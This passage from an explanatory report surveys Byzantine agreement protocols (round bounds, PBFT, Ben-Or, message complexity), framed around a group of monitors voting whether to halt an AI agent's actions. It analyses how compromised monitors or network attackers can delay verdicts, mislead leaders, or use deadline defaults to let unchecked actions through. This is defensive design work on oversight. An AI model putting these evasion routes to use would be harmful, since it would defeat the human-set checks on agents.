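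Karlin and Yao (1984) and Chor, Merritt and Shmoys (1989) proved a lower bound on this risk. As Ghinea, Klasovitá and Liu-Zhang (2026) restate it, a protocol that stops after r rounds fails with probability at least (c × r)^(−r), where c is a constant, if the number of possible failures is a fixed share of the group. The bound matters only for deadlines shorter than t + 1 rounds, because a deterministic protocol can remove the risk in t + 1 rounds.

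For decades, known protocols did not come close to this limit. Ghinea, Goyal and Liu-Zhang, in *Round-Optimal Byzantine Agreement*, put the failure probability of earlier protocols at 2^(−r) or more. Their 2022 protocol was the first to match the limit, but it needs a trusted party to set up special signatures beforehand. A protocol that fails with probability 2^(−r) needs 20 rounds to reduce the risk to one in a million, whereas the limit would allow eight with c set to one.

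Very short deadlines are even riskier. *On the Round Complexity of Randomized Byzantine Agreement* (2019) proves that if at least a quarter of the group may be compromised, the chance of finishing after one round is at most about one half. If more than a quarter may be compromised, no protocol can be certain to finish after two rounds. Both results apply to the running example, where two of the seven monitors may be compromised.

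### Constant expected rounds with signatures

The shared-coin protocol needs someone to supply the coin. Feldman and Micali showed in 1988 that monitors can produce one themselves and still agree in a constant expected number of rounds, if fewer than a third are compromised. Katz and Koo extended this to any compromised minority, so n = 2t + 1 monitors are enough to tolerate t compromised ones. Their protocol needs signatures, a common list of public keys and private channels between monitors.

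It replaces the coin with a randomly chosen leader. In each attempt, the monitors first check whether one verdict already has enough support. Those that find none copy the leader's verdict. To choose a leader, the group draws a random number for each monitor and picks the monitor with the lowest. Every monitor contributes to each number and must fix its contribution before learning anyone else's. The monitors do this with *verifiable secret sharing*, in which a monitor splits a secret number into pieces and distributes them. The compromised monitors can't work out the number from their own pieces, but the group can reveal it later even if the monitor that chose it refuses to help. The final number is the sum of all contributions, wrapped around to stay within a fixed range, so one correct contributor is enough to make it random.

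Standard forms of secret sharing assume that monitors can already broadcast reliably, which is what the group is trying to achieve. Katz and Koo avoid this assumption by making each candidate for leader pass on the broadcasts needed to draw its own number. If a candidate distorts them, the other monitors can detect it and stop trusting that candidate. Monitors may still end up with different views of a compromised candidate, but they get a common, correct leader at least half the time.

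Katz and Koo calculate an expected total of at most 56 rounds. A correct leader emerges after two attempts on average, and everyone finishes within two more. Four attempts of seven rounds make 28, and preparing the first leader election adds 28. Later papers often cite 29 rounds for this protocol, but that is the average number of rounds per broadcast in a long series, when the group prepares its leader elections during earlier broadcasts. It doesn't account for monitors finishing one broadcast, and so starting the next, at different times. When Katz and Koo account for this, each additional broadcast takes 89 rounds. An operator who wants a verdict on every action of an agent should use the larger figure. Without signatures, and with fewer than a third of the group compromised, a single agreement takes at most 23 expected rounds.

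In 2019, Abraham, Devadas and colleagues reduced the expected number of rounds for n = 2t + 1 to 10 against a *fixed adversary*, which must choose whom to corrupt before the protocol starts. The literature calls this a static adversary. Each attempt takes four rounds:

1. The monitors report to a random leader which verdict has the best support so far.
2. The leader proposes a verdict.
3. The monitors vote on the proposal and forward it to each other, to check that the leader told everyone the same thing. A monitor commits to the verdict if it receives t + 1 votes for it and sees no contradictory proposal.
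4. Monitors that have committed notify the rest.

More than half of the monitors are correct, so the group needs fewer than two attempts on average. Two attempts take eight rounds. An opening round to exchange signed votes and a closing round bring the total to 10.

An *adaptive adversary* chooses which monitors to corrupt while the protocol runs. It could wait until the group names a leader and take over that leader before it proposes anything. Repeating this could delay the verdict for t attempts. To prevent this, every monitor makes a proposal before anyone knows who the leader will be. The adversary could still take over the leader afterwards and sign a contradictory proposal in its name, so each proposal must collect signatures from t + 1 monitors before the leader is named. This takes two extra rounds. Attempts now last seven rounds, and the expected total rises to 16. These figures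 hold even if the adversary can withdraw messages a monitor sent in the round it was corrupted.

The 2019 protocol is faster than Katz and Koo's partly because it assumes more. A trusted dealer must distribute keys in advance, and the group must be able to produce a shared coin in one round. Signature chains always finish in t + 1 rounds, so for n = 2t + 1 the 2019 protocol is faster than they are on average only with at least 21 monitors against a fixed adversary, or at least 33 against an adaptive one. Katz and Koo's protocol needs at least 113 monitors to be faster than signature chains on average.

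A group that broadcasts all its votes in parallel should also use one leader for all the broadcasts in each attempt. If a hundred broadcasts each depended on a separate coin toss, the slowest would need about eight attempts on average instead of two. Katz and Koo adopt the shared leader from Fitzi and Garay.

The expected number of rounds remains constant when some monitors lie and others only lose messages. *OmniBA*, by Kamp, Loss and colleagues, compares several protocols for such mixed failures, with expected counts from 18.1 to 44 rounds. Its own protocol takes an expected 18.1 rounds if fewer than half of the monitors have any fault and 32.2 if fewer than three quarters do. But the paper assumes a weaker adaptive adversary that can't withdraw messages already sent.

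### When the opponent sees everything

All these constant round counts rely on secrets, such as signing keys or random numbers that monitors haven't revealed yet. An *all-seeing adversary* has unlimited computing power and can read every message and every monitor's internal state, including all coin tosses up to the current round, but it doesn't know how future tosses will fall. The literature calls this the "full-information" model. Neither secret sharing nor signatures protect against such an adversary, so the group again needs at least 3t + 1 monitors.

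Goldwasser, Pavlov and Vaikuntanathan showed in 2006 that monitors can agree in a number of rounds proportional to log n, where n is the number of monitors, even if the adversary sees everything. This requires that the adversary's choice of victims is fixed and that the compromised share stays slightly below a third. If the adversary can instead choose victims during the run but cannot read private channels, the expected number of rounds stays constant. An adversary with both powers can force more rounds because it can look at the tosses and then corrupt exactly those monitors whose tosses it wants to change.

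Dufoulon and Pandurangan describe a simple coin that can withstand a few such corruptions. Each monitor sends everyone a random +1 or −1, and the sign of the total is the result. With a hundred monitors, the total is typically about ten away from zero. An adversary that corrupts five monitors after seeing their choices can change five values from +1 to −1, which shifts the total by ten. In about a third of cases, the total is too far from zero for this to change the sign, and all correct monitors get the same result. Dufoulon and Pandurangan prove that the coin keeps a constant chance of success for any group size n, as long as the adversary corrupts at most half the square root of n monitors. If the coin fails, the group tries again.

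Chor and Coan (1985) had already found a way to handle more corruptions. They divided the group into small committees that take turns tossing the coin, so the adversary has to use up corruptions on one committee after another. Their protocol takes about t / log n expected rounds. It was the first to beat t + 1 rounds against this kind of adversary, and nobody improved on it for four decades.

Dufoulon and Pandurangan's improvement was to choose the committee size according to t. Suppose 10,000 monitors must tolerate 100 corruptions. If they form four committees of 2,500, the adversary needs about 25 corruptions to spoil each committee's coin, so it can spoil all four. If they form 25 committees of 400, it needs about ten corruptions per coin, so it can spoil only ten coins, leaving 15 unspoiled. In general, the adversary cannot spoil every coin once there are more than about 4t²/n committees.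 The protocol uses somewhat more committees than that, so that at least one of the unspoiled coins very likely shows the right verdict. It takes about t² log n / n rounds, or t / log n if that is fewer. If the adversary corrupts fewer than t monitors, the protocol finishes correspondingly sooner.

### How long an all-seeing adversary can delay the verdict

Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or proved in *Tight lower bound for randomized synchronous consensus* (1998) that an all-seeing adaptive adversary can force about t/√(n log n) expected rounds even if it can only crash monitors. In their proof, the adversary sees each round's tosses and then crashes about √(n log n) more monitors to keep the outcome undecided. They also gave a protocol for crash faults that matches this bound. For compromised monitors, a wide gap remained between the bound and the best protocols. Dufoulon and Pandurangan conjectured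 that their protocol was close to the best possible.

Efron (2026), in *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary*, proved in July 2026 that the conjecture is nearly right. An all-seeing adaptive adversary can force an expected number of rounds of order t²/(n log n). When t is much smaller than n, this matches Dufoulon and Pandurangan's protocol except for a factor of log² n. The proof has three steps:

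1. *Make the monitors finish close together.* Efron adds a short exchange of messages to the end of any given protocol, so that all correct monitors finish within a constant number of rounds of each other. If one of them is still undecided in round R, then none of them can have decided much earlier. The adversary may later corrupt the undecided monitor, and the run will still count as slow because the others were undecided too.
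2. *Find a slow run that can happen by chance.* For any fixed sequence of coin tosses, some combination of initial votes and crashes keeps the protocol running for R rounds, with at most one crash per round. The number of combinations is limited. With seven monitors and one round, there are eight patterns of votes to consider and 57 ways to crash at most one monitor, which makes 456 combinations. Each sequence of tosses is slow for at least one of them, so at least one combination must be slow for 1/456 of all sequences or more. For R rounds, the adversary can likewise choose a combination in advance that gives a slow run with a probability of at least about n^(−R), up to a constant in the exponent. Chor, Merritt and Shmoys used the same counting argument for their bound on the risk of failure.
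3. *Turn this small chance into a likely outcome.* The adversary watches each message before it arrives. If a message would make the slow run much less likely, the adversary corrupts its sender and substitutes a more favourable message. It also changes some messages that look harmless, because many small nudges add up. Efron proves that an event with probability p can be forced in this way with about √(n log(1/p)) corruptions.

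For the slow run from step 2, log(1/p) is about R log n, so the adversary needs about √(nR log n) corruptions. With t corruptions, it can keep the monitors undecided for about t²/(n log n) rounds.

In Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or's attack, doubling the delay takes twice as many crashes, because the attacker can't use a monitor again after crashing it. Efron's attack, however, needs only about 1.4 times as many corruptions to double the delay, because a compromised monitor can keep sending false messages in every later round.

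Efron got the first draft of step 3's central lemma and its proof from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. He gave the model three earlier papers, described the counting argument and asked whether tools for biasing coin tosses could be adapted to agreement. After about two hours, the model produced a candidate proof, which he edited and simplified with its help.

These bounds apply only to ordinary computers. *Fast quantum Byzantine agreement* (2005) gives a protocol with a constant expected number of rounds against the same kind of adversary, but its monitors must exchange quantum information.

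### A thousand monitors with 300 possible corruptions

The table evaluates each formula for n = 1,000 and t = 300, with all unknown constants set to one and logarithms taken to base 2. Except in the first row, the values show only how the formulas scale and do not predict actual numbers of rounds.

| Result | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic minimum | t + 1 | 301 |
| Chor and Coan's protocol (1985) | t / log n | 30 |
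| Dufoulon and Pandurangan's protocol | the smaller of t² log n / n and t / log n | 30 |
| Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or's lower bound (1998) | t / √(n log n) | 3 |
| Efron's lower bound | t² / (n log n) | 9 |

Efron's formula is the square of Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or's, so it raises the lower bound from 3 rounds to 9. The best protocols take 30, which leaves some room for improvement when a large share of the group may be compromised. Dufoulon and Pandurangan's committees do not help here, because t² log n / n is almost 900. At this group size and with these constants, they are faster than Chor and Coan's only if t is below about ten.

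The constants can considerably change the number of rounds. For these values of n and t, Dufoulon and Pandurangan's protocol schedules at least 90 committees with two rounds each, so it could run for 180 rounds or more, although it stops earlier if the monitors agree.

### Which opponent to plan for

If seven organisations each run one monitor on their own hardware, an attacker who breaks into one can't read the memory or keys of the others. Breaking into another organisation usually takes much longer than a few rounds of messages, so for most attacks the set of compromised monitors is fixed during a run. But an attacker can knock a monitor offline within seconds by flooding it with traffic, and may do so as soon as the group names it leader. It is therefore safer to assume an adversary that is adaptive but can't see the monitors' internal states. For a large group with signatures and the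 necessary setup, this assumption raises the expected number of rounds from 10 to 16.

Monitors that share a cloud account or a physical machine are more exposed, because someone with access to the host may be able to read all their messages, keys and random numbers. Efron mentions side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing or power use, as one reason for renewed interest in all-seeing adversaries. If the attacker can also take control of any monitor, it can exceed the limit of t, and no protocol will help. The all-seeing model fits an attacker that can read everything but control only a few monitors.

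Against such an attacker, a small group should not rely on coins or signatures. The oral-messages protocol uses no secrets, so seven monitors can still agree in three rounds with two of them compromised, however much the attacker can see. Five monitors could tolerate two compromised members by using signatures, but they would lose that protection as soon as the attacker read a correct monitor's key.

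## Agreement without a guaranteed delivery time

The round counts so far hold only if a message still missing at the end of a round proves a failure. But monitors that communicate over the public internet, or that run language models on a busy server, may have no deadline they can rely on. If B is silent, it may have crashed or its message may still be on the way, and the others can't tell which, however long the silence lasts. A group that waits for all seven monitors can be held up forever by a single crash. If it goes ahead with six, B's vote may arrive a moment later, and it might have changed the verdict.

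*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that every deterministic protocol that always keeps the monitors in agreement has a possible run in which no monitor ever decides. This holds even if at most one monitor may crash, none of them lies and every message eventually arrives intact. The proof assumes that the monitors have no synchronised clocks and no other way to detect a crash.

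### How an adversary can postpone the verdict forever

As in the shorter proof of the t + 1 bound, the adversary tries to keep the outcome undecided. Here it needs no crashes, because it can choose the order in which messages arrive.

Some combination of initial votes must leave the outcome open. Suppose instead that the votes alone always determined the verdict. Seven votes to halt give "halt" and seven votes to continue give "continue", so if the votes flip one at a time, the verdict must change at one of the flips, say D's. Suppose D is silent from the start. The other six can't wait for it, because it may have crashed, and they can't know how it voted. They therefore reach the same verdict whichever way D voted, which contradicts the claim that flipping D's vote changes the verdict.

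The adversary must also deliver every message eventually, and it can always do so without settling the outcome. Take a message from C to D, and suppose that its arrival always settled the verdict, whenever it happened. Since both verdicts are still possible, there must be a second message with the following property: the verdict is "halt" if C's message arrives just before it and "continue" if C's message arrives just after it. There are two cases:

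- The second message goes to another monitor, say E. Then the order can't matter, because neither D nor E can tell which of them received its message first.
- The second message also goes to D. Then only D knows the order. If D falls silent before reading either message, the other six must decide without it. But D may only be slow, and when it resumes, the order in which it reads the two messages should still determine the verdict that the others have already reached.

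Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the adversary can deliver C's message at some point and keep the outcome open. It then does the same with the oldest message to the next monitor, and so on in rotation. In the resulting run, every message arrives and no monitor crashes, yet no monitor ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow this, because the group must be ready to go on without any one member. In a synchronous system, the adversary had to crash a monitor for each round of delay, so it eventually ran out of crashes, but here it can delay the decision forever without crashing any.

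Crashes are harmful only if they can happen during the run. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always finishes if a majority of the monitors are working at the start and none of the working monitors crashes later. With seven monitors, each working monitor waits to hear from three others and then tells everyone whom it heard from. The working monitors can all use these reports to identify the same core group of at least four and apply a fixed rule to its votes.

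Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer showed in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* (1987) that agreement is also impossible if messages arrive on time but one monitor may run arbitrarily slower than another. An operator whose monitors are language models would therefore have to limit both how long they think and how long their messages take.

The theorem proves that an endless run is possible, but not that it is likely. Fischer and colleagues concluded that practical systems need either more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. Most later protocols take one of these approaches, although the survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* also lists failure detectors and stronger means of synchronisation.

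### Deciding once delays settle

Guessing a deadline and treating any monitor that misses it as faulty does not solve the problem. Dwork and colleagues explain that if the guess is too short, all the monitors may soon count as faulty, and the guarantees cover only correct ones. An attacker can also exploit the rule. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, that relied on timing in this way. An attacker could get the group to expel correct members by slowing down their traffic, which is generally easier than breaking into them.

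Under partial synchrony, where message delays eventually stay within a bound, Dwork and colleagues require agreement and validity at all times, but require a decision only after the bound starts to hold. A protocol that meets these requirements can't produce disagreement even if the bound never holds. Any disagreement would occur at some moment, and the bound could still start to hold after that, so the protocol would have failed under partial synchrony too. In practice the bound only has to hold long enough for the group to finish.

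Their protocol for signed messages needs 3t + 1 monitors. The monitors take turns as leader, and each turn lasts four rounds. With seven monitors, of which two may be compromised, a turn runs like this:

1. Each monitor sends the leader a signed list of the verdicts it can accept. A monitor that has locked a verdict accepts no other.
2. If at least five monitors accept the same verdict, the leader proposes it to all, with the five signed lists as proof.
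3. Each monitor locks the proposed verdict and confirms this to the leader. With five confirmations, the leader decides.
4. The monitors show each other their locks. A monitor drops its lock if it sees a valid lock on the opposite verdict from the same turn or a later one.

If A decides "halt", at least three of the five monitors that confirmed are correct and stay locked on "halt". At most four monitors can then accept "continue", and a leader needs five. This reasoning doesn't depend on timing, so late messages can't cause disagreement. Once delays settle, the correct monitors see each other's locks and soon have at most one verdict locked among them, so every correct leader succeeds. Each monitor decides during its own turn, so the group may need a full rotation. Dwork and colleagues' limit is 4(n + 1) rounds after delays settle, or 32 for seven monitors.

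### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually called PBFT, is faster because all monitors can decide under the same leader. They designed it for copies of a service, such as a file system, that must carry out clients' requests in the same order. The leader gives each request a number, and the group makes sure no two correct copies carry out different requests under the same number.

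Take four monitors, A to D, of which one may be compromised. Two signed requests are waiting, one to halt the agent and one to let it continue, and the monitors will follow whichever becomes number 1. A is the leader, and the protocol has three phases:

1. *Pre-prepare.* A sends the others a proposal that "halt" should be number 1.
2. *Prepare.* Each monitor that accepts the proposal tells all the others, provided it hasn't already accepted a different request as number 1 from this leader. A monitor that holds the proposal and matching messages from two of B, C and D (its own may be one of them) has proof that three monitors support "halt". Castro and Liskov call this a prepared certificate.
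3. *Commit.* Each monitor with such a certificate tells all the others. A monitor that has three of these messages, counting its own, carries out the request.

The first two phases prevent a compromised leader from getting both requests accepted as number 1. Each request would need support from three of the four monitors. As in phase-king, any two groups of three share a correct monitor, which supports only one request.

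The third phase protects the verdict if the group replaces its leader. Suppose the monitors acted after the second phase, and the leader, A, is compromised. A proposes "halt" to B and C but not to D. C receives B's message and acts, but C's own messages are slow, so B has no certificate yet. A, B and D then replace the leader. A conceals what happened, and neither B nor D has a certificate to show, so the new leader may propose "continue". With the third phase, C would act only after receiving messages from three monitors that hold certificates. At least two of those monitors are correct. A new leader must hear from three of the four monitors, so it always hears from at least one correct monitor that holds a certificate.

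The monitors use timers to decide when to replace a leader. A monitor starts a timer when it knows of a waiting request. If the request isn't carried out in time, the monitor stops cooperating with A and sends everyone a call for B, the next leader, to replace A, along with its certificates. When B has calls from two other monitors as well as its own, it sends them to everyone as proof that it may take over. If the calls contain a certificate for number 1, B must propose the same request again, and the others check that it does. Then the prepare and commit phases start over.

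Three rules keep these replacements from continuing forever. Each failed replacement doubles the next timer, so the timers eventually outlast the actual delays. A monitor that sees t + 1 others calling for a later leader joins them, even if its own timer is still running. Fewer than t + 1 calls have no effect, so one compromised monitor among four can't replace a correct leader. Since leadership rotates, at most t compromised leaders can serve in a row.

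The timers affect only when the group decides. The protocol in Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) guarantees that an attack that blocks traffic can delay replies to clients until the attack ends, but cannot make those replies wrong. In their tests, a file system running on the protocol with four or seven copies was between 2 percent faster and 24 percent slower than ordinary systems without copies.

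With a correct leader, a client's request takes five message delays: one to reach the leader, three for the phases and one for the reply. Castro and Liskov reduce this to four by letting the copies carry out a request after the second phase and undo it if a new leader replaces that request with another. A monitor that cuts off an agent's access might be able to use this shortcut, but one that releases a payment can't take it back.

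### The leader can leave out two votes

In the example with four monitors, the leader can choose the verdict because the monitors check only that they all follow the same request. To hold a real vote, they can add a step that Castro and Liskov suggest for values that differ between copies, such as clock readings. The leader collects signed values from 2t + 1 monitors, the group agrees on the whole bundle, and every monitor applies the same calculation to it. A verdict then takes four message delays, one for the votes and three for the phases.

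With seven monitors, the bundle holds five votes. The leader can't wait for more, because two monitors may be compromised and never answer. But the two missing monitors may instead be correct but slow, in which case two of the five that answered may be compromised. That leaves three correct votes, just enough to outnumber the two false ones. This is why the group needs more than 3t members when delays are uncertain, whether or not it uses signatures.

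The lack of a guaranteed delivery time also weakens the vote. In a synchronous system, a threshold of three halt votes guaranteed a halt whenever three correct monitors voted for one. Now a compromised leader can bundle its own vote and its partner's with those of any three correct monitors it chooses. If four correct monitors vote to halt and one votes to continue, the leader can assemble three votes for continuing and two for halting. A halt is certain only if all five correct monitors vote for it. No other threshold helps: with two, the compromised monitors could halt the agent on their own, and with four, they could keep it running against the votes of all five correct monitors. A correct leader can reduce the problem by waiting a little for the last two votes, but the group can't force a compromised leader to wait.

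### Ben-Or's protocol: tossing coins until the votes line up

Randomness removes the need for delays ever to settle. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, published the first such protocol. Its simpler version handles crashes and works whenever n is greater than 2t. Seven monitors, of which two may crash, make repeated attempts:

1. Every monitor sends its current verdict to all and waits for five verdicts, counting its own. If at least four of them agree, it proposes that verdict to all. Otherwise it sends a blank proposal.
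2. Every monitor waits for five proposals. If at least three name a verdict, it decides on that one. If one or two do, it adopts the verdict without deciding. If all are blank, it tosses a coin.

No monitor waits for more than five messages, so two crashes can't block the group. Two monitors can't propose opposite verdicts, because each verdict would need four of the seven votes. If monitor A decides "halt" after seeing three proposals for it, any other monitor that collects five of the seven proposals sees at least one of those three. All the others therefore adopt "halt" and decide on it in the next attempt.

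The coin tosses defeat the adversary from the 1985 proof because it can't plan message delays around future tosses. But each monitor tosses its own coin, so in a large group the results rarely all match. Ben-Or notes that the expected number of attempts may grow exponentially with the size of the group, but stays constant if t grows no faster than the square root of n.

A complete proof for the crash version took almost thirty years. Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, showed that the protocol works even if the adversary can read every message and every monitor's state. They proved that with n monitors, each pair of attempts succeeds with probability at least 2^(−2n), or one in 16,384 for seven monitors. This is a lower bound used in the proof, not an estimate of typical speed. They also found that giving all monitors the same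 coin, which should speed up agreement, can prevent this protocol from ever finishing if a third or more of the group may crash.

Ben-Or's protocol uses higher thresholds to tolerate compromised monitors, and n must be greater than 5t. Tolerating two compromised monitors therefore requires a group of at least eleven, which is more than the running example has. Ben-Or wrote that he didn't know whether 5t was the best possible limit. Later protocols work with 3t + 1 monitors, and some finish in constant expected time, but they are much more complicated.

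### Why counting rounds becomes misleading

In Ben-Or's protocol, n monitors, of which up to t may be compromised, number their messages by round. Each monitor moves on as soon as it has n − t messages for the current round, whatever those messages contain. In *Why Canonical Rounds Fail for Optimal Byzantine Resilience* (October 2025), Attiya, Flam and Welch call these canonical rounds. They prove that if n is greater than 3t but no greater than 5t, no protocol built on such rounds has a limit on its expected number of rounds that holds against every adversary. Seven monitors with two compromised fall into this range.

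A small example has five monitors, A to E, one of which is compromised, so each monitor moves on after receiving four messages. Suppose B and C vote "halt", A and D vote "continue", and E is compromised. D's messages to B and C are slow, as are B's messages to A and D. E behaves towards B and C as if it had voted "halt", and towards A and D as if it had voted "continue".

B and C hear only from A, B, C and E. For all they know, A is the compromised monitor and D is a slow one that also voted "halt". All correct monitors would then have voted "halt", so validity requires B and C to decide "halt". A and D hear only from A, C, D and E. For all they know, C is compromised and B is a slow monitor that voted "continue", so they must decide "continue". If the protocol limited its expected number of rounds, the adversary could delay the slow messages for that many rounds, and in some run the correct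 monitors would reach opposite verdicts.

If monitors also discard messages that arrive after their round has ended, the adversary can prevent any decision. Protocols for 3t + 1 monitors avoid both results by waiting for particular contents, such as confirmations of the same value from enough other monitors, rather than for a fixed number of messages.

A protocol with no limit on its number of rounds can still finish quickly. Suppose A's vote takes a full second to reach the others, while all other messages take a millisecond. B to G can go through about a thousand rounds of empty messages before the vote arrives. In a synchronous system, the same second might be a single round. Attiya and colleagues therefore also measure time in units of the longest delay between correct monitors. By that measure, the wait for A's vote takes one unit, however many rounds go by. Comparing an asynchronous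 protocol's number of rounds with the three rounds of signature chains would be a poor way to tell which is faster.

### From rounds to seconds

Even synchronous rounds are hard to convert into time if the monitors' clocks are inexact. Attiya, Dwork and colleagues (1991) studied this problem for crash faults in *Bounds on the Time to Reach Agreement*. In their model, a message takes at most a known time d but usually arrives sooner. The longest delay that actually occurs in a run is δ. Each monitor measures time by counting its own steps, and C is the ratio of the longest possible step time to the shortest.

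Suppose d is ten seconds and C is two. To be sure that ten seconds have passed, a monitor must count enough steps to cover ten seconds even if it is running fast. If it is running slowly, those steps take twenty seconds. A protocol with t + 1 rounds that waits this long in each round takes about (t + 1) × C × d.

The 1991 algorithm needs at most one such wait, so it takes about 2tδ + Cd. In each phase, monitors may decide only one of the two verdicts, and the permitted verdict alternates. A monitor that leaves a phase without deciding sends everyone that phase's number, and one such message is enough to move the others to the next phase. A monitor that decides sends the next phase's number instead, which prevents the others from deciding the opposite verdict in that next phase. A monitor therefore has to wait for a timeout only if it receives no message with the current phase's number, and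 then every monitor still running decides in that phase.

| Time in the worst case, with d = 10 s, δ = 0.5 s and C = 2 | 7 monitors, t = 2 | 100 monitors, t = 33 |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout in every round | 60 s | 680 s |
| The 1991 algorithm | 22 s | 53 s |

The algorithm saves time when messages arrive well before the deadline. If they all took the full ten seconds, it would save nothing in this example. The paper proves that in that case no algorithm can guarantee agreement in less than (t − 1)d + Cd, which is 30 seconds for seven monitors, so one long timeout is unavoidable in the worst case.

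PBFT waits for a timeout only when a leader fails. With a correct leader and messages that take half a second, seven monitors reach a verdict in four message delays, or two seconds, however cautiously the operator sets the timers. Signature chains with ten-second rounds always take 30 seconds, even with perfect clocks. If the first two leaders in PBFT are compromised and silent, and the timers start at ten seconds, the verdict takes a little over 20 seconds. But if an attacker keeps delaying messages, there is no upper limit on how long PBFT takes. Signature chains still finish on time in that case, but they may give different monitors different verdicts.

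### When time runs out

An agent waiting for permission to act can't wait forever, so the operator must decide whether the action stays on hold or goes ahead if the monitors haven't reached a verdict by some deadline. Compromised monitors can exploit either choice by staying silent.

| If there is no verdict in time | Two compromised monitors of seven | Two compromised monitors, and an attacker who blocks a third one's messages |
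|---|---|---|
| Hold the action | can delay it | can stop it for as long as the blocking lasts |
| Let it go ahead | can get it through if the deadline is too short | can get it through whatever the deadline |

Seven monitors running PBFT can still decide if two go silent, because PBFT needs only five of them. But if an attacker also cuts off a correct monitor by flooding its connection with traffic, only four are left, and the group can't decide.

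If actions go ahead by default, this attack lets a dangerous one through without any false messages. A short deadline is risky even without this attack. Suppose an action goes ahead after five seconds without a verdict, and the monitors' timers run for ten. A compromised leader can hold back each proposal for nine seconds, so every action goes ahead before the group has judged it, and the monitors never replace the leader because it always proposes before their timers run out. The deadline should therefore be long enough for the group to get past t compromised leaders in a row, which in the example above means well over 20 seconds.

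Going ahead by default can also make the monitors disagree. If each monitor guards its own site, A may receive the last message it needs for "halt" just before the deadline, while B receives it just after. A's site then blocks the action and B's lets it through. A later deadline doesn't prevent this, because the 1985 proof shows that no rule can guarantee both that the monitors reach a verdict and that they all reach the same one. Holding the action avoids the conflict, since a hold isn't a verdict. B's site may allow an action later than A's does, but no site allows one that the group ends up rejecting.

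The drawback is that an attacker can stop the agent at any time. Stopping a payment usually just delays it. For an agent steering a vehicle or cooling a reactor, stopping may itself be dangerous, so the operator needs a third option, such as a simple controller that brings the equipment to a safe state without the monitors' approval. An operator can also set the default separately for each kind of action, holding those that can't be undone and letting the rest go ahead before the monitors reach a verdict.

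## How many messages agreement costs

Besides rounds, a protocol costs traffic. In most of the protocols described so far, every monitor writes to every other monitor in each round, so the number of messages grows at least with the square of the group's size. Dolev and Reischuk (1982), in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement*, examined how much of this traffic is unavoidable when one monitor broadcasts its vote. They proved that every deterministic protocol has runs in which the correct monitors send at least

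- order n + t² messages, even with signatures, and
- order nt signatures, or order nt messages if the monitors can't sign.

With constant factors included, the exact minimum is (n − 1)/2 or (1 + t/2)² messages, whichever is larger, and n(t + 1)/4 signatures. For seven monitors with two possible failures, the minimum is four messages and six signatures. For a hundred monitors with 33 possible failures, it is 306 messages and 850 signatures. Civit and colleagues later extended the t² bound from broadcast to agreement problems with any validity condition, except trivial ones that monitors can satisfy by, for example, always answering "halt".

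### Why a monitor must hear from enough others

The t² part of the bound holds because an adversary can cut off any monitor that receives too few messages. Suppose G broadcasts its vote to the other six monitors, and two of the seven may be faulty. A monitor that receives no messages still has to record some vote for G, and at least three of the six must default to the same one. Say this default is "continue", and A and B are among the three.

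1. In the first run, G votes "halt", and A and B are faulty. They exchange no messages with each other, and each ignores the first message it receives from C to G. Otherwise they follow the protocol. C to G are correct, so they must all record "halt".
2. Suppose A receives only one message from C to G in this run, and it comes from C.
3. In the second run, A is correct. B is faulty in the same way as before, and C is faulty only in that it doesn't send A that one message. A now hears nothing, so it sends the others exactly what it sent in the first run.
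4. D to G can't tell the two runs apart, so they record "halt" again. A has heard nothing and records "continue".

The correct monitors disagree in the second run, even though only two monitors are faulty. The same argument works if A's only message came from G, with G as the faulty monitor in place of C. A must therefore receive at least two messages in the first run, and so must B, for a total of at least four. For larger t, the adversary uses about half of its failures to isolate a set of monitors and the other half to silence every monitor that sends a message to one member of that set. Each of 1 + t/2 monitors must then receive at least 1 + t/2 messages.

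No monitor lies in either run, so signatures don't help. Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine Agreement Needs Quadratic Messages* (2019) points out that the bound already holds for omission faults. It doesn't hold for crashes, because C has to stop writing to A while still writing to D, and a crashed monitor stops writing to everyone. In 1995, Galil, Mayer and Yung found a broadcast protocol for crash faults that needs only order n messages, according to Lewis-Pye's *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (2026).

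The bound on signatures comes from a different attack, which uses two runs without failures, one in which G votes "halt" and one in which it votes "continue". If A exchanges signatures with only t other monitors over both runs, an adversary can corrupt those t and have them treat A as in the first run and everyone else as in the second. A then records "halt" and the rest record "continue". Every monitor must therefore exchange signatures with at least t + 1 others. Without signatures, a monitor can be sure only of who sent it a message directly, so each message proves no more than one signature would, and the same minimum applies to messages.

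### What the t² messages pay for

Lewis-Pye separates two tasks that the bound combines. The group has to reach a point where only one verdict is still possible, and then every correct monitor has to learn that verdict. In his protocol, each monitor listens to a fixed sample of the others, and the sample size doesn't grow with the group. This completes the first task with only order n log n bits. Once the verdict is settled, correct monitors making up a small share ε of the group may still hold the wrong one. One more round in which every monitor writes to every other, followed by a majority vote, corrects them but brings the total communication back to order n².

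Lewis-Pye adapts the proof above to show that any deterministic protocol needs on the order of n + t² messages just to get one message to every correct monitor, whatever the messages contain.

An operator who can accept a few monitors reaching the wrong verdict could leave out the last round. With a hundred monitors and ε set to 5 percent, fewer than five uncompromised monitors would end up with the wrong verdict if no more than 28 are compromised. But Lewis-Pye proves only that suitable samples exist and doesn't calculate their size. With a hundred monitors, the samples might have to include nearly all of them.

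### Counting messages for seven monitors

The oral-messages algorithm needs 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 reports for G's vote, and so 1,092 for all seven votes.

Signature chains need far fewer messages. G sends its signed vote to six monitors, and each relays it once to the other five, which makes 36 messages. No monitor has anything new to send in round three. If G is compromised and signs both verdicts, each of the six may relay two values, which makes up to 60 relayed messages.

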